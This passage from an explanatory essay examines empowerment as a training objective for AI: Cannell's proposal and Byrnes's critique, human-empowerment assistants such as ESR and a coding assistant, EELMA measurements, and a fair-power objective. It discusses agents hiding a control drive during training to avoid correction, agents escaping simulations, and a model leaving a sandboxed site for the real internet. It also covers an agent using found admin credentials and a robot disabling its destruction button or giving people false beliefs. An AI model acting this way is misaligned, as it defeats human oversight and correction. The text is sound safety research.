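Thorstad finds further reassurance in language models. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a system would do. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an AI may know what people want and still not do it. And a robot that has learned only from its own movements has no such moral knowledge.

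### From a maze to a world with people in it

A small robot trained on empowerment in an empty maze learns to walk to a junction. Calling this a desire for power would be misleading, because the robot may have learned only which way to turn in each corridor, and it has no way to influence a person it meets.

Several things would have to change before the same reward led to power over people. The agent's sensors would have to register what people do, because influence it can't perceive adds nothing to its reward. It would also need skills that work on people, such as persuasion, payment or threats, and it would need to look far enough ahead. In the continuous worlds, a run of Ji and colleagues' SEE method covers about 400 steps, or 20 seconds at 20 actions per second. An agent with that horizon has no incentive to prevent a shutdown planned for the next day.

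Many AI agents already plan further ahead and deal with people, but their developers train them mainly on text and tasks, not on empowerment. The danger would come from combining those abilities with an empowerment reward. It made sense for the SEE agents in Crafter to kill zombies to stay in control, but nothing in their reward would have made them treat a person in their way differently.

### Cannell's proposal to redirect the drive

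Jacob Cannell, who wrote the forum essay mentioned earlier that derives most human drives from empowerment, sees the drive as a useful beginning for a safe AI. He expects any highly capable AI to need something like empowerment and curiosity in order to learn. He proposes to let it start out selfish, and to change whose empowerment it values before training ends:

1. The agent learns inside a simulation cut off from the outside world, motivated by its own empowerment and by curiosity.
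2. As it learns to predict this world, it builds models of the other agents in it, including what they want and what they can do.
3. The designers find those models and connect them to the agent's reward.
4. The agent finishes its training with other agents' empowerment as its goal, in place of its own.

Cannell thinks a selfish AI and an altruistic one could be nearly identical. Both would predict the future and estimate empowerment, and they would differ only in whose empowerment they maximise. Designers of the altruistic AI wouldn't have to write down human values, because people with almost any long-term aims benefit from having more options. He accepts that maximising people's empowerment leaves out their short-term values, which the agent would have to learn separately.

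The third step is the hardest. Cannell's main idea for it comes from the brain, where he thinks simple inborn detectors help to locate more complicated concepts learned later. For example, a crude detector for facial expressions or tone of voice would tend to fire at the same moments as a child's learned sense of how someone else feels. The brain could use that correlation to find which learned concept to attach a reward to. Another option is to find a trained network's model of other agents and build it into the next network's reward.

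Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies AI modelled on the human brain, considers the outline plausible and works on the third step himself. But he doubts that it would produce exactly the intended goal, and thinks one should judge the plan by whatever goal it would really produce. He also doubts that human empowerment is the right target:

- **People need to spend their power.** An AI that always wants people to have more options later will never want them to use those options up, and might change people so that they no longer want to. Cannell replies that one could set a date, for instance by having the AI maximise people's empowerment in 2048 and not care what they do with it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would solve that particular problem.
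- **Good things may come apart from empowerment.** Friendship helps people to cooperate, but a system of automated contracts might do it better, and an AI might then remove the feelings of trust that it had made unnecessary. Cannell answers that the AI would also have a model of people's short-term values and a conservative definition of humanity that rules out changing people too much.
- **Influence can be meaningless.** If an AI chose between 10,000 futures according to how often a person blinked in the next hour, that person's actions would determine a great deal without the person knowing it. Cannell replies that a proper calculation would consider everything the person could do in each future and how many options would remain afterwards.

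Cannell's reply about blinking is incomplete, since counting possible actions doesn't show whether the person understands what those actions do. His reply about friendship relies heavily on the learned model of human values, which empowerment was supposed to make less necessary. Byrnes suspects that with a good enough model, the empowerment term would be unnecessary or even harmful.

Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about how much a simulation can show. Cannell wants the simulated agents to lack concepts such as computers and simulation, so that they can't work out that they are in one and try to escape. Byrnes supports such tests, but points out that an agent that behaves well while ignorant of the real world might behave differently once it learns about it. Cannell compares this to the difference between people born in the year 0 and people born in 2000, which he thinks has had little effect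 on human values.

Both an altruistic AI and a selfish one would begin by building their own abilities, so Cannell accepts that it may be very hard to tell them apart by what they do or say. He would rely on the simulations and on tools for inspecting networks. His plan therefore depends on whether later training can replace a drive from earlier training.

### What would fine-tuning do to the drive?

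The same uncertainty applies to ordinary empowerment pre-training. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier don't settle it, because they measured how well agents learned the task but not whether a preference for control remained.

How the designer uses empowerment affects how easily they can remove the drive for control. Garg and colleagues' exploration bonus is separate from the policy, so the designer can tell when it is gone, although habits it encouraged may remain. In Schneider and colleagues' agents, the drive is in the policy's weights, so the designer has no separate bonus to switch off.

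Fine-tuning should remove a habit that lowers the agent's reward, as long as the agent visits the places where the habit occurs. For example, an agent will learn to stop returning to a junction when its goal is elsewhere. But fine-tuning doesn't directly correct habits that have no effect on the reward. A delivery robot with nothing to do between deliveries may still go wherever it has the most control. It may also revert to the old habit in rooms it never entered during fine-tuning.

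An agent can learn to value something useful and then keep pursuing it when it no longer helps. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in a world with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects this kind of error to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied worlds. The example also uses the same reward throughout, so it doesn't show what would happen to a drive from one stage of training in the next.

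More troublingly, fine-tuning might hide the drive rather than remove it. An agent that understood its training might do the task well to avoid correction and gain more control later. It would have to represent control as a goal, make long-term plans and know that it was in training. A gridworld policy that turns a position into a move can do none of this, but a more capable agent might. Good performance on the task would then be no evidence that the drive was gone.

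One could test for a leftover drive in a simulated world even with fairly simple agents. Researchers would pre-train one group on empowerment and another on novelty, leave a third group without pre-training, and fine-tune all three until they did the same tasks equally well. They would then give the agents choices that the task reward had left open:

- two equally long routes to the goal, one of which passes through a place with more control
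- free time after the task is finished
- a switch that will turn the agent off once the task is done, and that it can disable
- extra control that costs some task reward, to find out how much the agent will give up for one more bit
- resources that would increase its own options but reduce those of another agent

If the empowerment group consistently chose control and the other groups did not, the drive would have survived. Repeating the test during longer fine-tuning would show whether it fades. To look for a suppressed drive, the researchers could briefly train all the groups on empowerment again and compare how quickly the old behaviour returned. However, a quick return might also mean that the agents had kept useful skills.

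Another group could be fine-tuned with a penalty that works against the drive. Turner developed one called attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to do a set of other tasks. In his experiments, it made agents more cautious about side effects, even when he generated those tasks at random. Combining it with empowerment pre-training would show whether an agent can keep the faster learning without continuing to gain control.

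## Can the objective be people's empowerment instead of the agent's?

Researchers have built several small assistants whose reward is people's empowerment instead of their own. These assistants serve the person from the start, whereas Cannell's proposal would redirect a selfish drive partway through training. The channel runs from the person's actions to the future, and it includes the assistant's behaviour because that affects what the person's actions can achieve. The results are encouraging for narrow jobs such as completing code. But an assistant that maximises a person's options can still leave that person unable to get what they want, and it can take control away from other people.

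Suppose a person stands in the corner of a grid, and both neighbouring cells hold boxes the person can't move. The person's one-step empowerment is zero. It rises to 1 bit if the assistant moves one box out of the way, and to 1.58 bits if the assistant moves both. Nobody has to write a reward for the person's task, and the assistant doesn't have to guess where the person is going, which matters because a wrong guess could make things worse.

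Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (*AvE*, 2020) added a reward for a person's empowerment to an assistant's training. To their knowledge, they were the first to use this idea successfully with real people. They approximated the person's empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the end points varied, which becomes harder as the world gets larger.

### Estimating a person's influence

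Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed the first version that scales to larger worlds. Their assistant maximises the person's effective empowerment, added up over time:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, I(A^H_t; S_+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the person's policy, $\pi_R$ is the assistant's, and $A^H_t$ is the person's action at step $t$. The method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), trains three networks. The first, $\phi$, describes the current state together with both parties' actions. The second, $\phi'$, leaves out the person's action. The third, $\psi$, describes a later state. The networks learn to pick out the later state that really followed from among states that followed at other times. The assistant's reward is then

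$$r = (\phi - \phi')^\top \psi \;\approx\; \log \frac{P(s_+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s_+ \mid s)}$$

up to a constant. If a person ends up in the kitchen 60% of the time after turning left, but only 15% of the time overall, then turning left and arriving in the kitchen is worth $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If a locked door means that they end up in the same place whatever they do, the reward is zero, so the assistant has a reason to open the door.

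The first test was a gridworld in which a simulated person walked to a goal and the assistant could move blocks. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than *AvE* but ended up about as good. With more blocks, ESR did much better, and *AvE* did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The second test was Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a partner trained to imitate human play. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens. "Reward inference" is an assistant that tries to infer what its partner wants.

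| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, the ESR assistant followed its partner's lead instead of finishing the dish closest to ready. It waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full.

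Myers and colleagues did not test ESR with real people, and the method requires the assistant to observe the person's actions. Entirely predictable behaviour has no effective empowerment, so someone who always wants the same thing and pursues it directly scores zero however much the assistant helps.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025; presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write too much, so the programmer accepts a long block and then has to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption.

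Here the person's action is the next token they write, $\ell^H$, and the future is the text that comes later, $\ell_+$. Given the text so far, $\ell$, the person's effective empowerment cannot exceed the uncertainty about their next token:

$$I(\ell^H; \ell_+ \mid \ell) \;\leq\; H(\ell^H \mid \ell) \;\approx\; -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell^H \mid \ell)$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is a language model's estimate of how likely that token is. If the model can predict what the person will write, writing it gives the person almost no influence, so the assistant may as well do it for them. The method therefore takes an existing program, cuts it off at a random point and finds the longest continuation that the model considers sufficiently likely. It then trains the assistant to write that continuation and stop.

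For example, suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 97%, 90% and 40%. The first four together have a probability of 85%, but all five together have a probability of only 34%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer. In effect, the objective now trains the assistant on text that, according to the model, a person would very likely write.

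Ellis and colleagues tested the result with 18 people in a double-blind study. Each participant worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One had the empowerment training, with a much looser threshold of about 6%. The other had no extra training and could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

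| | Empowerment training | No extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference, equivalent to 14 of the 18 participants, was statistically significant (p = 0.015), and so was the 31% higher acceptance rate. Most participants (61%) also found the empowerment assistant's suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. Participants rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. Because the empowerment assistant made fewer suggestions, they accepted about 17 from it, compared with about 21 from the other. The empowerment assistant's advantage seems to have been that it interrupted participants less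 and left them less to undo.

In a larger test, another language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Empowerment training raised this simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on continuations chosen regardless of how predictable they were.

These results support training an assistant to stop when it becomes unsure, but they are weaker evidence for empowerment as the objective. The method never estimates how a suggestion changes what the programmer can do later. None of the comparison systems stopped when its own confidence fell, so that simpler rule might have worked as well. The programs the assistant was trained on also came from a language model, Gemma, rather than from people.

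These assistants are not evidence for empowerment pre-training either. Llama had already learned how people write code from a huge amount of text, and the method depends on that knowledge to decide what is predictable. Empowerment therefore comes after pre-training on text, whereas the proposal is to start with it. ESR's assistants start from scratch, but helping the person is their final task, and nobody then trained them for a different one.

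### Measuring a language model's own influence

An assistant that gives people more control may also gain control itself, so it would be useful to measure how much control it has. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner estimate this from recordings of what an agent read, did and later read. Their method, EELMA, needs no goals or rewards. It first turns all text into numerical descriptions of its meaning, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as nearly the same state. Then, much as ESR does, it compares two predictions of the later text, one made with knowledge of the agent's action and one without.

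In text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values can be calculated, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order. When the researchers told agents not to reason before acting, the agents' empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle.

Song and colleagues then compared empowerment with task reward for four language models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of the four areas, the rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94, where 1 means the two measures gave the same order. In the fourth, shopping, the measures were unrelated, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. With all four areas combined, the correlation was only 0.39. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, it was 0.71.

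The measure is misleading when an agent's influence is useless. One model left the simulated Reddit for the real internet in 40% of its runs, which raised its empowerment but didn't help with its tasks. In τ-bench's retail section, where all the models nearly always failed, the smallest ones scored highest on empowerment because they invented varied invalid commands and received varied error messages.

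Jumps in EELMA's estimates could, however, help a developer notice an agent gaining access it was not supposed to have, without listing every case in advance. When an agent found an administrator's login details and entered the correct password, the estimate for that action was 0.15 bits, compared with −0.11 for wrong passwords. (The approximation can produce negative values.)

### Options that nobody wants

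Byrnes's objection that people need to use up their options also applies to these assistants. Myers and colleagues warn that such an assistant might try to stop a couple from having a child, because parents have less choice about things like where to go on holiday.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the conflict can be total. Suppose a person has one of four goals, three steps to reach it, and a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. The assistant can make the goals reachable or make the switches work, but not both.

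| Assistant's choice | Person's empowerment | Chance of reaching their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Switches work | $3 \log_2 8 = 9$ bits | 0% |
| Goals work | $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits | 100% |

At each step, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing, which gives eight choices. The goals allow only 13 possible histories, since the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none. An assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the switches, and adding more switches strengthens this preference without limit.

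Consistently reversing an agent's controls does not reduce its empowerment, but it causes problems for a person who trusts the labels. If every button in a lift sends it to the wrong floor, passengers won't reach the floor they want until they learn the new layout.

These are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal and no labels were scrambled. The rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on how reliably people could reach their goals was still only 0.58.

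### Which person, and over what horizon?

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to a five-by-five gridworld where an assistant learned to increase one user's effective empowerment by moving boxes. In 27% to 56% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities, the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random. One assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it did not help the user.

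An assistant that guessed the user's goal instead was no better for bystanders, who lost out in 49% to 96% of layouts. The difference was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, in which case the goal-guessing assistant harmed the bystander in 96% of layouts and the empowerment assistant in 27%.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment, and it made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned less reward, and the mathematics doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

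Whoever sets the assistant's horizon also makes a choice on the person's behalf. Suppose a person has 2 bits of empowerment each day in their workshop. An assistant could close it for ten days to install new tools, after which the person would have 3 bits a day. The assistant leaves the workshop open if its discount factor is 0.95 per day and closes it if the factor is 0.99, regardless of what the person would prefer.

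### Adding up people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, respond to these objections by replacing channel capacity with the ability to reach goals. The assistant doesn't try to find out what a person wants. It considers a wide range of goals and estimates, for each goal $g$, the discounted probability $C_h(s,g)$ that person $h$ would reach it if they tried. The person's power is

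$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1 and the suggested value is 2. Someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four goals they choose has zero, because the formula favours reliability. The board of useless switches adds nothing, since no goal depends on it.

To combine many people's power, Heitzig and Potham start from principles such as treating everyone alike and preferring a more equal distribution, and derive

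$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

A larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the people with the least power. With $\xi = 1$ and two people, the results are:

| First person's power | Second person's power | Combined power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.00 |
| 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.68 |
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0 bits | 4 bits | −0.09 |
| 0 bits | 20 bits | just below 0 |

If two people each start with 1 bit, no gain for one can make up for taking away the other's last choice between two options. This protection weakens as the number of people grows. With three people and $\xi = 1$, large enough gains for two of them can outweigh the third person's loss. Protecting one person against gains for a million others would require a $\xi$ of about 20.

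Two discount factors set the horizon. One controls how much a person's distant goals count, and the other controls how much weight the assistant gives to people's future power. This makes the choice of horizon explicit, but someone still has to set both factors.

The new measure also takes human error into account. An assistant maximising channel capacity would offer as many options as possible. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a fairly error-prone person picks the option they want 60% of the time from a menu of six, but 28% from a menu of 20. Their power is 1.09 bits with six options and 0.65 with 20, so the assistant offers six. In another model, where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, the assistant asks for confirmation once before acting.

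*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper, trained a simulated robot on a similar objective. A locked door stood between a person and their goal, and the robot didn't know what the goal was. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The simulation included only one person, so the experiment did not test how the objective divides power between people.

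The objective also brings back part of the shutdown problem. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would usually let a person pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. The more its help adds to a person's power, the more likely it is to disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that made their goals easier to reach. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this behaviour is undesirable, since the robot would do these things only when they increased people's combined power. That defence depends on the robot's estimate of its usefulness and on its list of goals people might have. If the list doesn't include being able to get rid of the robot, the robot won't count losing that ability as a reduction in people's power.
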